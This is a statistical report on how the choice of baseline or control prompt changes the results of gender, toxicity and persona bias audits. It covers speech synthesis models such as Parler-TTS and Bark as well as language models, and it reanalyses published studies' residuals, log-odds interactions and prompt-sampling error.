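The number of control clips is mostly responsible. The expected count comes from the combined share, so it lies somewhere between the occupation's own share and the control's. If there are n occupation clips and m control clips, and the control's share is c, then

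O − E = [m/(m + n)] × (O − n × c)

The last bracket is the gap, expressed in clips. The fraction in front of it sets how much of the gap enters the residual, which is half with 500 control clips, four fifths with 2,000 and ten elevenths with 5,000. A large control group also pulls the expected number of male fishermen down towards the control's low male share, which makes the denominator √E smaller and the residual larger. The printed figure for "fisherman" measures different things in different rows. The 11.1 measures the shortfall of female clips, while the 22.0 and 26.6 measure the excess of male clips.

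If all three groups had contained 500 clips and their shares had stayed the same, the residuals for "fisherman" would have been 11.1, 11.7 and 11.5. The darker shading in the neutral column therefore results from using ten neutral sentences but only one empty prompt.

Sharpe (2015), in *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant*, distinguishes this residual from an "adjusted" one, which also accounts for the table's row and column totals. The rule of thumb that values beyond about 2 deserve attention applies to the adjusted residual, which explains why the speech paper can mark "engineer" on Mini v1 as significantly biased with a residual of only 1.2. But the adjusted residual also grows with the number of clips, so it would not have measured strength any better. The raw shares, listed in the speech paper's appendix, are a better guide to how strongly a word shifts the voices.

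### Three attempts to remove the bias

The question of what to compare with also comes up in the last part of the experiment, where Kuan and Lee tried adding three phrases to the style prompt for 27 occupations: "paying attention to diversity", "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female", and "if all individuals can be <occupation> irrespective of their gender". They conclude that none works reliably and that some overcorrect.

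Mentioning diversity raised the raw female share for "fisherman" on Large v1 from 10.4% to 45.8%, but lowered it for "plumber" on Mini Expresso from 43.8% to 34.7%. The reminder that the job "can be male or female" brought the female share for all 27 occupations on Mini Expresso to between 96% and 99%. "Manager" went from 46.6% to 97.8%, further from both an even split and the average of every control. This phrase reads as even-handed, but it affected the voices much more than most of the occupations did.

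The paper's scores for these attempts are hard to interpret. Under its stated convention, a negative score means that the bias increased. But "Midwife" on Mini v0.1 has a negative score for the diversity phrase, even though its female share fell from 86.6% to 72.8%, towards the shares for all of the controls. It is again safer to rely on the shares than on the scores.

The target is also unclear for many occupations. If a phrase had raised the share of women among Mini Expresso's managers from 46.6% to 60%, it would have removed most of the bias measured against the neutral sentences but increased the bias measured against the empty prompt by half.

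### Ten sentences are a small sample

The chi-square test treats the 5,000 neutral clips as independent draws from a single share, but they come from ten sentences, each with its own share. On Mini Expresso those ten shares have a standard deviation of 16.6 points, so a typical neutral sentence is about as far from the 63.7% average as "manager", which is 17.1 points away. The campfire sentence is more male than "manager", and the autumn leaves sentence is only 3.4 points more female.

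Psychologists have known about this problem for half a century. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), on the evaluation of language models, traces it to a 1973 article by Clark, which named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher tests a few words or sentences, treats them as the only ones of interest, and then draws a conclusion about language in general. That conclusion may depend on which items happened to be in the sample. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a similar mistake, in which researchers treat a single output as representative of everything a prompt might produce. Kuan and Lee avoid this second mistake, but adding more clips cannot make up for having too few prompts.

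The arithmetic is simple. With K control prompts and n clips from each, the variance of the average share is approximately

σ²(between prompts)/K + σ²(within prompts)/(K × n)

More clips reduce only the second term, which is tiny here. The standard error of the neutral average on Mini Expresso is 0.7 points based on the number of clips alone, but 5.3 points once differences between sentences are included. Even an unlimited supply of clips from the same ten sentences would only lower it to 5.2. The 5,000 clips estimate the neutral average about as precisely as 84 clips would if each came from a different sentence.

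The same number of clips could have given a much more precise estimate. If the auditors had used 100 sentences with 50 clips each, and the sentences had varied as much as these ten do, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points.

Messing (2026) makes the general case for treating prompt wordings as a random sample in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In two applications, to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as prompt and judging model were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. The equivalent figure for the neutral sentences on Mini Expresso is 87%. In Messing's safety data, however, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of judging model accounted for far more. Messing requires all the wordings to express the same task, whereas neutral sentences about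 a campfire and a snowfall differ in content. An auditor can find out how much results vary between prompts only by running several of them.

Results for the occupation prompts vary as well. For "manager" on Mini Expresso, the published margin across the five templates is 12.6 points. The spoken words can also matter. With a blank style prompt on Mini v1, the margin across the ten spoken sentences is 9.8 points, about two and a half times what random draws would give. A later study by researchers at the same university suggests how much new templates can change the result. *The Binding Effect* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used ten new templates and measured 86% female voices for "electrician" on the large Parler-TTS model and 63% on the small one. Kuan and Lee had found the reverse order, with 62.8% on Large v1 and 88.8% on Mini v1. Other differences in set-up may have contributed.

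Combining the margin for "manager" with the variation among the controls gives a rough 95% range for each comparison on Mini Expresso:

| "Manager" compared with | Gap in points | Margin, counting clips only | Margin, counting prompts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | +25.8 | ±6 | ±13 |
| Generic personas | +13.9 | ±5 | ±32 |
| Neutral sentences | −17.1 | ±5 | ±17 |

Only the gap from the empty prompt is now clearly different from zero. The comparison with the personas is now almost uninformative, because there are only four of them, in two pairs about 30 points apart. "Manager" is slightly less female than "person" and "regular person", and far more female than the other two. The gap from the neutral sentences is borderline.

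The empty prompt keeps a narrow margin of error because it has only one version, so there are no other versions to sample. The result therefore applies only to the comparison between "manager" and a blank field.

The result for "fisherman" still changes direction under this stricter treatment. Its voices are 18 points more female than under the empty prompt, with a margin of error of about 9, and 25 points more male than under the average neutral sentence, with a margin of about 14. The two comparisons measure different things, and sampling error cannot explain their opposite results.

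The margins also depend on which sentences the auditor treats as neutral. Kuan and Lee picked ten at random from candidates written by GPT-4o, and all ten describe nature, the weather or the outdoors. At best they represent other sentences of that kind. Sentences about tax rules or bus timetables might give a different average.

There are also two ways to test whether "manager" stands out. An auditor can check whether its share differs from the average for neutral sentences, using the standard error of 5.3 points, or whether it shifts the voices more than an arbitrary irrelevant sentence would, using the standard deviation of 16.6 points. The second test seems more appropriate for a claim that the model has learned something about managers and gender, and "manager" fails it on Mini Expresso.

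A cruder check, which needs no statistics, is whether an occupation's female share falls outside the range of all fifteen control prompts. On Mini Expresso, 14 of the 104 occupations have a higher female share than every control, so they skew female whichever control the auditor picks. Most are jobs stereotypically assigned to women, such as nurse, nanny, midwife and receptionist. Sheriff is also among them, at 96.2%, and it exceeds every control on the other three models too. No occupation on Mini Expresso falls below all fifteen controls, but barber, butcher and fisherman do on Large v1. Fisherman is 27 points below the most male of the neutral sentences.

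## Speech experiments that chose other baselines

Kuan and Lee could leave the style prompt blank because Parler-TTS takes it separately from the words to be spoken. Bark, a text-to-speech model from Suno, has no style prompt and takes only the words and an optional speaker prompt that specifies a voice. Without a speaker prompt, the voice depends on the words and on chance, so a control for Bark has to be text the model can read aloud.

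Puhach, Payberah and Székely (2025), in *Who Gets the Mic?*, tested whether the voice Bark generates follows gender stereotypes in the text. They wrote 26 first-person sentences about professions from WinoBias, such as "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer". Another 60 sentences of the form "I am a provider" contained words that people associate with men or women, such as "gallant" or "tutu". They generated each sentence ten times with Bark, without a speaker prompt. The ten neutral control texts were eight Wikipedia abstracts and two standard phonetics reading passages, including the Rainbow Passage.

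### What counts as neutral for Bark

Bark produced at most 30% female voices for most of the neutral texts. The exceptions were the abstracts on Welsh schools and on a sea slug. Puhach and colleagues first took the Rainbow Passage's female share, 29%, as Bark's default, then replaced it with a regression intercept of 45.9%. Across all the professions, about 60% of the voices were female.

| Baseline | Female share | Professions (about 60%) compared with it |
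|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Passage | 29% | 31 points more female |
| Profession sentences with a man's or woman's name added, averaged | 45.5% | 14.5 points more female |
| Regression intercept | 45.9% | 14 points more female |
| Equal shares | 50% | 10 points more female |

All four comparisons show a skew towards women, but the largest gap is three times the smallest. For a single profession with a share between 29% and 50%, even the direction of the skew would depend on the baseline.

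The regression intercept is a model's estimate, and probably a poor one. Puhach and colleagues fitted the regression to recordings of the Rainbow Passage and of the profession sentences with names added ("My name is David. I work as a developer"). The recordings used a male speaker prompt, a female one or none, which the regression codes as −1, 1 and 0. Because the regression is linear, this coding puts the estimated share without a speaker prompt exactly halfway between the other two. For a neutral text, the fitted shares are about 91% with the female prompt and 1% with the male one, so the estimate without a prompt is 45.9%.

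Without a speaker prompt, the regression predicts about 57% female voices for sentences with a woman's name and 35% for those with a man's, but the measured figures were 80% and 11%. The regression therefore fits recordings without a speaker prompt poorly, and the profession test used only such recordings.

The Rainbow Passage's 29% was at least measured under the right conditions, but a description of a rainbow has little in common with a remark about a quarrel at work. If Bark tends to use women's voices for first-person remarks, the 31-point gap includes that tendency as well as any effect of the professions. A sentence such as "I work here. I argued with someone" would have controlled for more of these differences. The study's closest equivalent is the average over the sentences with names, but that is a fair baseline only if men's and women's names shift the results equally in opposite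 directions.

The study's cut-offs are also based on equal shares. Puhach and colleagues call a word female-inclined if at least 70% of its recordings sound female, and male-inclined if at most 30% do. These limits are symmetrical around 50%, not around 29% or 45.9%. "Mechanic" was the only profession that leaned male in both runs, but a share of 30% would be slightly above the Rainbow Passage's, so "mechanic" may hardly have changed the voices relative to that baseline.

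Ten recordings are also too few to classify a profession. If every profession had a true female share of 60%, chance alone would make about ten of the 26 look female-inclined and one or two look male-inclined. The study found eight female-inclined professions and one male-inclined. Six of the eight leaned female again in the second run, where chance alone would produce about three, so some professions probably differ from the rest. They include "CEO", "analyst" and "cook", which WinoBias lists as stereotypically male.

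### Comparing professions with each other

The study's main test needs no neutral baseline because it compares stereotypically male professions with stereotypically female ones. This Mann–Whitney test pairs each profession in one group with each profession in the other and counts how often the stereotypically female one has the higher share of female voices. If the stereotype makes no difference, this should happen in about half of the pairs. The result was p = 1.0, meaning the pairs split about as evenly as possible.

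The test uses only the order of the professions. A default that raised every share by the same amount would not change that order, and neither would converting the shares to log-odds. Two auditors who disagree about whether Bark's default is 29% or 50% must therefore get the same p-value.

For the same reason, the test cannot show whether professions affect the voice's gender at all. It would give the same result if both groups matched the default or both were 30 points above it. It also misses associations that do not follow the American occupational statistics behind WinoBias. If Bark tends to give both CEOs and librarians a woman's voice, the librarian result fits the stereotype and the CEO result contradicts it, so they cancel out.

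The two groups could still differ despite the p-value of 1.0. The published recall figures imply 62% female voices for the stereotypically male professions and 60% for the stereotypically female ones. If the 26 professions split evenly between the groups, random sampling alone gives that difference a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true share of female voices could still be up to ten points higher for the stereotypically female professions. The sentences may also have hidden part of the effect. WinoBias pairs a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, and the published example keeps both, so "designer" may have offset the effect of "developer".

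The female-associated words averaged 65% female voices and the male-associated words 50% (p = 0.007). We can measure this gap without a baseline, but we need one to tell which words caused it. Compared with equal shares of male and female voices, the male-associated words have no effect and the female-associated words account for the whole gap. Compared with the Rainbow Passage, both groups raise the share of female voices, the male-associated words by 21 points and the female-associated words by 36. The list also includes words such as "guy" and "housewife" that state the speaker's gender, so a matching voice for them is hardly a stereotype.

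Puhach and colleagues conclude that Bark shows no systematic bias, by which they mean that its voices do not systematically match stereotypes. *Speak Your Mind* (Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues, 2025), published a month later and also co-written by Székely, cites the same experiment as evidence of "systematic gendered tendencies" for certain prompts. The two descriptions give very different impressions of Bark, but they are compatible if the first refers to the professions as a whole and the second to particular words.

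### Checking that the voice can change

Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, tested speech-to-speech models, which hear a recording and answer in speech. They played male and female voices reading passages on stereotypically masculine, stereotypically feminine or neutral subjects, and used the neutral passages as the baseline. When five models repeated or reworded the passages, a stereotype that clashed with the speaker's voice did not reliably shift the output voice. This finding means little for three of the five models, because they always speak in a single built-in voice and could not have shown a shift.

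Bark passes this check. Its voices were 11% female with men's names added and 80% female with women's names added, so its even result for professions is not due to a fixed voice.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to state the speaker's gender, and the subject of the passage strongly affected the answers. OpenAI's audio model was wrong for 90% of the recordings in which subject and voice clashed, 29% of those with a neutral subject and 2% of those in which subject and voice matched. A clash therefore raised the error rate by 61 percentage points compared with the neutral baseline and by 88 points compared with matching content. The 29% error rate also shows that a neutral subject does not make the model rely on the voice alone.

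### The missing default in *The Binding Effect*

In *The Binding Effect*, a study of how several cues in one style prompt combine, Chen and colleagues treated equal shares of male and female voices as neutral. They tested 69 descriptors: two levels of social status, 27 careers and 40 personality traits. In their opening example, PromptTTS++ gives a "nurse" a female voice 99% of the time, but only 17% of the time when the prompt also describes the nurse as high-status and reckless.

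To measure such effects they convert each share to log-odds, L, which is zero at 50%. If two cues act independently, they reason, the log-odds for both together should equal the sum of the log-odds for each alone. The interaction is whatever remains:

I(1,2) = L(1,2) − [L(1) + L(2)]

They call an interaction moderate if it is statistically significant and larger than 1.0 in either direction, and strong if it passes a stricter test and exceeds 2.8.

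The formula works if a template with no cues in it gives 50% female voices. Suppose instead that the template has default log-odds L₀, and that the two cues add a and b to it without influencing each other. Then

L(1) = L₀ + a

L(2) = L₀ + b

L(1,2) = L₀ + a + b

and the formula gives

I(1,2) = (L₀ + a + b) − (2L₀ + a + b) = −L₀

The default appears once in the combined prompt, but the formula subtracts it twice. Two additive cues therefore show a false interaction of −L₀. This derivation is new to this report and does not come from Chen and colleagues.

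In Kuan and Lee's experiment, the large Parler-TTS model gave 75.7% female voices with an empty style prompt, which corresponds to an L₀ of 1.14. Two words that have no effect on the voice would each give 75.7% alone, and 75.7% together. But the formula adds L₀ to itself, predicts 90.7%, and counts the shortfall as an interaction of −1.14, which is beyond the threshold for a moderate effect. For such words, any default above 73.1% or below 26.9% would cross that threshold, and any default above 94.3% or below 5.7% would cross the threshold for a strong effect.

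The error changes sign for three cues, because the same derivation applied to their three-way formula gives a false interaction of +L₀. A model with a female default would therefore tend to show negative interactions for pairs of cues and positive ones for triples.

The remedy is to add L₀ back to each pairwise interaction. This is what it would do to some of the results for the large Parler-TTS model if its templates had a default of 75.7%:

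| Pair of cues | Reported interaction | With the default added back |
|---|---|---|
| Female-leaning career, female-leaning trait | −6.76 | −5.62 |
| High status, female-leaning career | −3.88 | −2.74 |
| Male-leaning career, female-leaning trait | −3.07 | −1.93 |
| High status, male-leaning career | +0.78 | +1.92 |

Five of the model's twelve pairwise interactions exceed 2.8 as published, but only the one in the first row would after the correction. The one in the last row would grow large enough to count as moderate. For a model with a male default, the correction would lower every pairwise figure.

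These corrected values are only an illustration, because the 75.7% comes from a blank style prompt, not from the templates in *The Binding Effect*. Measuring the templates' own default would take about 100 more recordings per model, on top of the 13,300 that Chen and colleagues describe. An empty template may also need a filler such as "person", which may not be neutral. The derivation also assumes that the template contributes the same amount however many cues it contains.

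Several reported interactions are far too large for the default to explain. To produce −6.76 without any real interaction, the template alone would have to give 99.9% female voices. But the exact size of an interaction can depend on the number substituted for a share of 0%, which has no finite log-odds. On PromptTTS++, high status and a male-leaning career have an interaction of +7.81, the largest positive value among the pairs. High status alone gave 0% female voices there. Replacing 0% with 1% for both cues gives the published value, while replacing it with 0.5% would have given about +9.2.

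Selection may also have inflated some interactions. Chen and colleagues built the combined prompts from the careers and traits with the most extreme shares in the first round. Some of those shares were probably extreme partly by luck, and would have been closer to the middle in a second round even without another cue. This could explain part of the −6.76 interaction, in which two cues with shares of about 99% each had a share of 92% when combined.

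The choice of 50% as the baseline also affects how the single cues look. On the large Parler-TTS model, the careers that *The Binding Effect* classes as male-leaning gave 77% female voices on average, which is 27 points above an equal split but barely above a default of 75.7%. Chen and colleagues recognise that the models have defaults and mention VoxInstruct's "female-skewed baseline prior", but their formula has no term for a default.

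### An instruction not to infer gender

If equal shares are the target, an obvious approach is to tell the model to ignore the stereotype. Four of the same researchers tried this in a later paper, *Training-Free Instruction TTS Gender Bias Calibration Using Model-Adaptive Steering* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They added the sentence "The speaker's gender is unspecified; do not infer it from occupation or persona" to each of 12,800 style prompts. They also tested their own method, which changes the model's internal values instead of the prompt.

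| Model | Female share, original prompts | With the instruction | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler Mini | 78.1% | 86.1% | 52.4% |
| Parler Large | 74.8% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| PromptTTS++ | 27.3% | 38.9% | 50.8% |
| VoxInstruct | 61.5% | 56.8% | 55.9% |

The instruction moved both Parler models further from an even split and the other two closer to it. With so many prompts, chance cannot explain any of these changes.

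It is less clear why the instruction raised the share of female voices. The instruction makes every prompt longer, and on Parler Mini v1, Kuan and Lee's nature sentences produced more female voices on average than a blank prompt did. Perhaps almost any extra sentence would have raised the share on that model. An auditor could test this by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length as a control for the instruction.

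The overall share of female voices is also the wrong measure of whether the model followed the instruction, which was not to infer gender from the occupation. A model that followed it would make nurses and plumbers sound female equally often, but not necessarily 50% of the time. For example, a model that gave 86% female voices for every occupation would have complied fully. The average could also be 50% for a model that ignored the instruction, if it gave 100% female voices for half of the occupations and 0% for the rest.

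The apparent successes look worse on this view. In PromptTTS++, the share of female voices rose from 53% to 78% for prompts that mention only a career, but stayed at about 20% for prompts that combine status, career and personality. The gap between the two kinds of prompt grew from 33 to 59 points as the overall share moved towards 50%. In VoxInstruct, the corresponding gap grew from 5 to 25 points. The instruction also made VoxInstruct's speech much harder to understand, with a transcription program getting 53% of words wrong, up from 32%.

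### Calibrating to equal shares

The steering method takes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a woman or a man, and averages the differences between the model's internal representations of them into a single direction. It then shifts the representation of every prompt without an explicit gender word along that direction. The size of the shift is tuned on 500 separate prompts to bring the share of female voices as close to 50% as possible.

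The method gets close to its target on three of the four models and somewhat less close on VoxInstruct. On the Parler models, however, it mostly shifts the overall female share and leaves the differences between descriptors in place. The descriptors' order barely changed, and the standard deviation of their female shares grew from 13.9 to 17.8 points on Parler Mini and from 18.1 to 25.5 on Parler Large.

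An equal shift in log-odds would produce this kind of widening. If two occupations at 90% and 75% female both fall by 1.65 in log-odds, they end up at 63% and 37%. These average 50%, but the gap between them has grown from 15 to 27 points. The model still associates the two occupations with gender as strongly as before. The gap was smaller at first only because the high default put both percentages closer to 100%. For PromptTTS++, by contrast, the standard deviation fell from 32.6 to 10.6 points, so the method reduced the differences between descriptors as well as the overall skew.

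Whether the wider gaps matter depends on how the voices are used. A company that needs equal numbers of male and female voices across a large catalogue gets roughly that, but a listener who hears only the mechanics' voices or only the nurses' may hear a more stereotyped mix than before.

An even split can also conceal a lack of variety. In *Beyond Controllability*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how many different-sounding speakers a model produces when given the same request repeatedly. For the general comparison, they used a generic persona prompt, "Speak like a person", with added wording about a neutral tone and a moderate pace. They compared the results with real recordings of the same texts from podcasts, debates and talk shows. All seven models produced a narrower range of voices than the recordings.

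They then requested female and male voices separately and treated equal variety as the standard. In five of the seven models, the female voices were substantially less varied. Qwen3-TTS scored 28.1 for male voices and 16.6 for female voices on a measure that roughly counts distinct voices, so a collection with equal numbers of male and female voices from that model would still have much less variety among the female ones.

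## Language-model experiments with empty prompts and generic personas

Auditors gave text generators empty prompts years before Kuan and Lee left a style instruction blank. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how readily the language models GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL write toxic text. These models only continued a text, so an empty prompt was easy to define. Each model received just a marker for the start of a document and wrote up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gehman and colleagues collected 10,000 such texts per model, and a commercial classifier, which has biases of its own, scored each text for toxicity between 0 and 1.

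They summarized the scores as the expected maximum toxicity. If t₁ to tₙ are the scores of n texts, this is the average of

max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

over many batches of n. To estimate it, they drew n texts at random from the 10,000, noted the highest score and repeated this 1,000 times. For batches of 100, GPT-2 reached 0.65.

The measure describes the worst text in a batch, so it rises with the size of the batch. For 25 texts from the same model and the same empty prompt, it is only 0.44. This matters for comparisons with real prompts, for which Gehman and colleagues used batches of 25:

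| Prompt given to GPT-2 | Expected maximum toxicity, 25 texts | Chance of at least one toxic text in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker only | 0.44 | 33% |
| Non-toxic opening of a sentence | 0.51 | 48% |
| Toxic opening of a sentence | 0.75 | 88% |

Harmless prompts make GPT-2 more toxic when the batches compared are the same size. Comparing the 0.65 for 100 unprompted texts with the 0.51 in the second row would wrongly suggest the opposite, because those batches differ in size.

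A rate per text can also be calculated from the last column. If each unprompted text is toxic with probability q, then 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.33, and q is about 1.6%. For the rows with sentence openings, the rate varies between openings, so the same calculation gives lower limits on the average rate: 2.6% for the non-toxic openings and 8.1% for the toxic ones.

The non-toxic openings are not neutral text, however. Gehman and colleagues took equal numbers of web sentences from four bands of toxicity and cut each sentence in two. About half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 22% of the opening halves were, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the beginnings of toxic sentences. GPT-2 may simply have predicted how those sentences would continue.

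The empty prompt also did not predict behaviour under other prompts very well. CTRL needs a label for the kind of text it should write, so its empty prompt contained a label for either web links or Wikipedia. With only the Wikipedia label, it was clearly the least toxic of the five models. But when given the non-toxic openings, it produced at least one toxic text in 25 for 44% of them, compared with 48% to 60% for the other models. Gehman and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. This reduced its chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 from 33% to 9% under the empty prompt, but the chance was still 59% after a toxic opening.

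### An empty prompt for a chat model

The empty prompt is harder to define for chat models. The software around a chat model puts every message into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks whose turn it is, and often adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Even when the message is blank, the model still receives the template and any system prompt, and its training to reply as a helpful assistant still applies.

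Researchers don't always control the system prompt a model receives. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes an experiment that sent twelve models the same system prompt, apart from the names of the assistant and its maker. The chat template for one model, Olmo Think, discarded the prompt because of how the software had labelled it, so the model ran with the template's built-in default instead. An auditor who leaves the system prompt blank may also get a default prompt.

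Nobody outside a commercial model's provider can rule this out. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the provider's system prompt from the application developer's system prompt and the user's message. An outside auditor can leave the developer's prompt and the user's message blank but can't read the provider's prompt.

Their experiment also shows that a control has to go in the same position as the demographic information it is compared with. They gave six commercial models demographic information about the user in the system prompt, in the user's message or not at all. All six showed more bias in their descriptions of social groups when the information was in the system prompt. If an audit put "a nurse" in the system prompt and "a person" in the user's message, part of the difference could come from the position.

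Researchers can remove the template from an openly available model and run something like the 2020 experiment. Kwon and Zou (2026) did this with sixteen models in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They collected 256,000 texts, each starting from one of 36 short openings, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS, wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. The Llama models leaned toward literature (9.1%), and DeepSeek's wrote about religion more often than the others did (4.6%).

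Six of the 36 openings may be less neutral than they look because they imitate step-by-step reasoning ("Let's break this down."), which could easily suggest a mathematics problem. But even if every text from those six had been about mathematics or programming, they would account for only 17 of the 52 percentage points, so GPT-OSS must also tend to write about these subjects after other openings.

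When Kwon and Zou put the same openings into a standard chat template, the models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted. Users see this default behavior in practice, but it is nearly useless for a bias audit because a request for clarification contains no person whose gender or race could be counted. Kuan and Lee did not have this problem because speech models always produce a voice. Without the template, there are more people to count, but those in GPT-OSS's output appear only in the texts that are not about programming or mathematics. Comparing them with the people in another model's short stories would confuse differences in topic with differences in the kinds of people the models describe.

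Removing the template leaves the effects of assistant training in place. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave a model eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food", 50 times each, before and after its training as an assistant. In every domain, the trained version concentrated on far fewer topics. The model's default responses are therefore partly a product of that training, and their skew under an empty prompt need not match the skew in the text the model learned from.

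### Subtracting the answer to "N/A"

Researchers also use empty inputs to correct a model's answers in classification tasks. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 label film reviews as positive or negative after seeing a few labelled examples. They found that it favoured labels that were frequent in the examples, close to the end of the prompt or common in its training data. To measure this preference, they replaced the review with "N/A" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Ideally, GPT-3 would have given each label a probability of 50%, but with one pair of examples it gave "positive" 61.8%.

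The correction divides each label's probability for the real review by its probability for the empty one, and picks the label with the larger result. Suppose the model gives a review a 60% probability of being positive:

positive: 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97

negative: 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05

Rescaling the two results to add up to 100% gives a corrected probability of 48% for "positive", so the label changes to negative.

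With two labels, this amounts to subtracting log-odds. The review's log-odds are 0.41 and those of "N/A" are 0.48, so the corrected value is −0.08, allowing for rounding. A bias audit does the same calculation when it measures the effect of "manager" by subtracting the control's log-odds.

Zhao and colleagues stress that the preference depends on the whole prompt, so changing the examples or their order would change the score for "N/A". *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) therefore runs the "N/A" input once for each order of the labels, keeping the examples and the heading unchanged. The equivalent in a bias audit is to run the control in every template used with the prompt under study.

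The correction improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues could measure this because the reviews had correct labels. For one prompt, they also calculated that raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have made GPT-3 right 94% of the time. Nobody has a correct label for the voice of a manager, so an auditor who subtracts a control can't check in this way whether the result is more accurate.

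Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker that stands for a hidden word. Later work found that such inputs carry content in some tasks. *LAMPO* (2024) points to labels such as "neutral" and "non-hate", which are sensible answers to "N/A", and objects that the correction treats any departure from equal label probabilities as an error. Suppose a model assigns "N/A" a 90% probability of being non-hateful and a harmless comment an 85% probability. After the correction, the model's probability that the comment is hateful is 61%.

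A different problem arises when the model has to compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that a model asked whether an answer follows from a question leans towards "yes" when both are "N/A", probably because they match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) had proposed using random words from the texts to be classified, matching their average length, and averaging the results over several such samples. This control resembles the real inputs in length and vocabulary, but *Batch Calibration* found that it failed on tasks that compare two texts.

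These methods are still in use. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) expresses several of them as one rule, under which the model should answer "positive" if the log-odds for a text exceed a reference point c. The methods differ only in whether they derive c from "N/A", random words, a null prompt or the average over the texts in the batch. The content-free inputs and the null prompt repaired the same conditions. But a condition counted as repaired if the share of positive answers was between 20% and 80%, so quite different values of c could have repaired the same condition.

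Using the batch average as the baseline requires no neutral text. In the speech experiment, it would mean comparing "manager" with the average of all 104 occupations. But it removes any skew that the whole batch shares. If 80% of the reviews are positive, a correction towards the average will mislabel some of them as negative. If an audit tests mostly jobs that the model associates with women, a gender-neutral job will look male.

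### No persona and "a person"

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses both an empty control and a neutral one. Models answer multiple-choice questions with no preceding message, after a neutral message, and after a message that displays a bias. The effect of the bias is the difference between the last two conditions, so the effect of having a preceding message cancels out. Each scenario has a single neutral message, which serves as the control for nine kinds of bias, so any slant in that message affects all nine results.

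Some persona studies use a similar design. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) includes a run without a persona as well as several neutral "distractor" personas. In other studies, the baseline leaves out only one attribute. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) compares stories about characters with and without an assigned personality, but the baseline characters still have an occupation and a gender setting (male, female or neutral).

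Fagan, Juyaal and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Samaritan*, tested what language models assume about an unspecified "person". They gave ten models 103 everyday situations, each worded in four ways, and asked them to rate from 1 to 100 how likely someone was to help a stranger. The control prompts described the potential helper only as "a person". On average, the models rated women 1.8 points higher than the control and non-binary people 6.7 points higher. Ratings for men differed significantly from the control in only three of the ten models. White and middle-aged people also tended to score close to the control. Fagan and colleagues suggest that the models treat an unspecified person as a white, middle-aged man.

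Their gender figures fit this reading fairly well. Men scored half a point below "a person" on average, which puts "a person" between men and women but much nearer to men. If the models treated "a person" as a weighted average of the two, men would have a weight of about 78%.

The figures for race fit it less well. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated white people 5.6 points above "a person", and every other racial group higher still. Its rating for "a person" therefore doesn't match its rating for white people, and it can't be an average of the groups listed because it is lower than all of them. Mentioning a race at all seems to raise the rating. GPT-4 Turbo did roughly the opposite, rating white people 7.6 points below "a person". A study that compared only white and Black people would have missed both effects, as Fagan and colleagues say of audits without a control. Comparing only Black people with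 "a person" would also mislead, because the whole difference would be attributed to being Black when, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, part of it comes from naming any race.

### Baselines in the neutrality-gap study

Ren and colleagues found that their simulated users' colour choices shifted with unrelated traits, even when the prompt declared no colour preference. They used several controls, each of which another study might have called "the baseline".

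| Control | What it tells the model about the user |
|---|---|
| No-information reference | The prompt gives no specific information about preferences |
| Role instruction only | The model is choosing on behalf of a single user |
| Baseline persona | The user prefers low risk, likes to confirm decisions, doesn't follow the majority, isn't competitive and cares about security |

Ren and colleagues tested eight models through providers' interfaces, using the baseline persona as the control. They asked each model 16 questions of taste, such as whether to choose vivid or plain wallpaper. Adding a sentence that described the user as risk-seeking raised the share of bold choices by an average of 43 percentage points, with increases of 10 to 80 points in individual models. Adding a sentence that described the user as cautious barely changed the share in any model. These results suggest that the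 models associate risk-seeking with bold design but don't associate caution with plain design.

However, the first and last traits of the baseline persona already describe a cautious user. Ren and colleagues deleted those two and repeated a version of the test on six openly available models, this time with 20 questions about colour. These are the shares of vivid choices, calculated from their published baselines and shifts:

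| Model | Full persona | Full persona + "cautious" | Shortened persona | Shortened persona + "cautious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.5% | 2.5% | 48.0% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 4.1% | 3.2% | 31.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% | 6.7% | 31.5% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 3.6% | 24.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.0% | 4.8% | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.2% | 1.3% | 11.7% | 1.5% |

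When a sentence in the prompt describes the user as cautious, Gemma makes nearly the same colour choices whichever persona the sentence is added to. The control results differ, so caution appears either to have no effect or to lower the share of vivid colours by 45 points, depending on which control is used.

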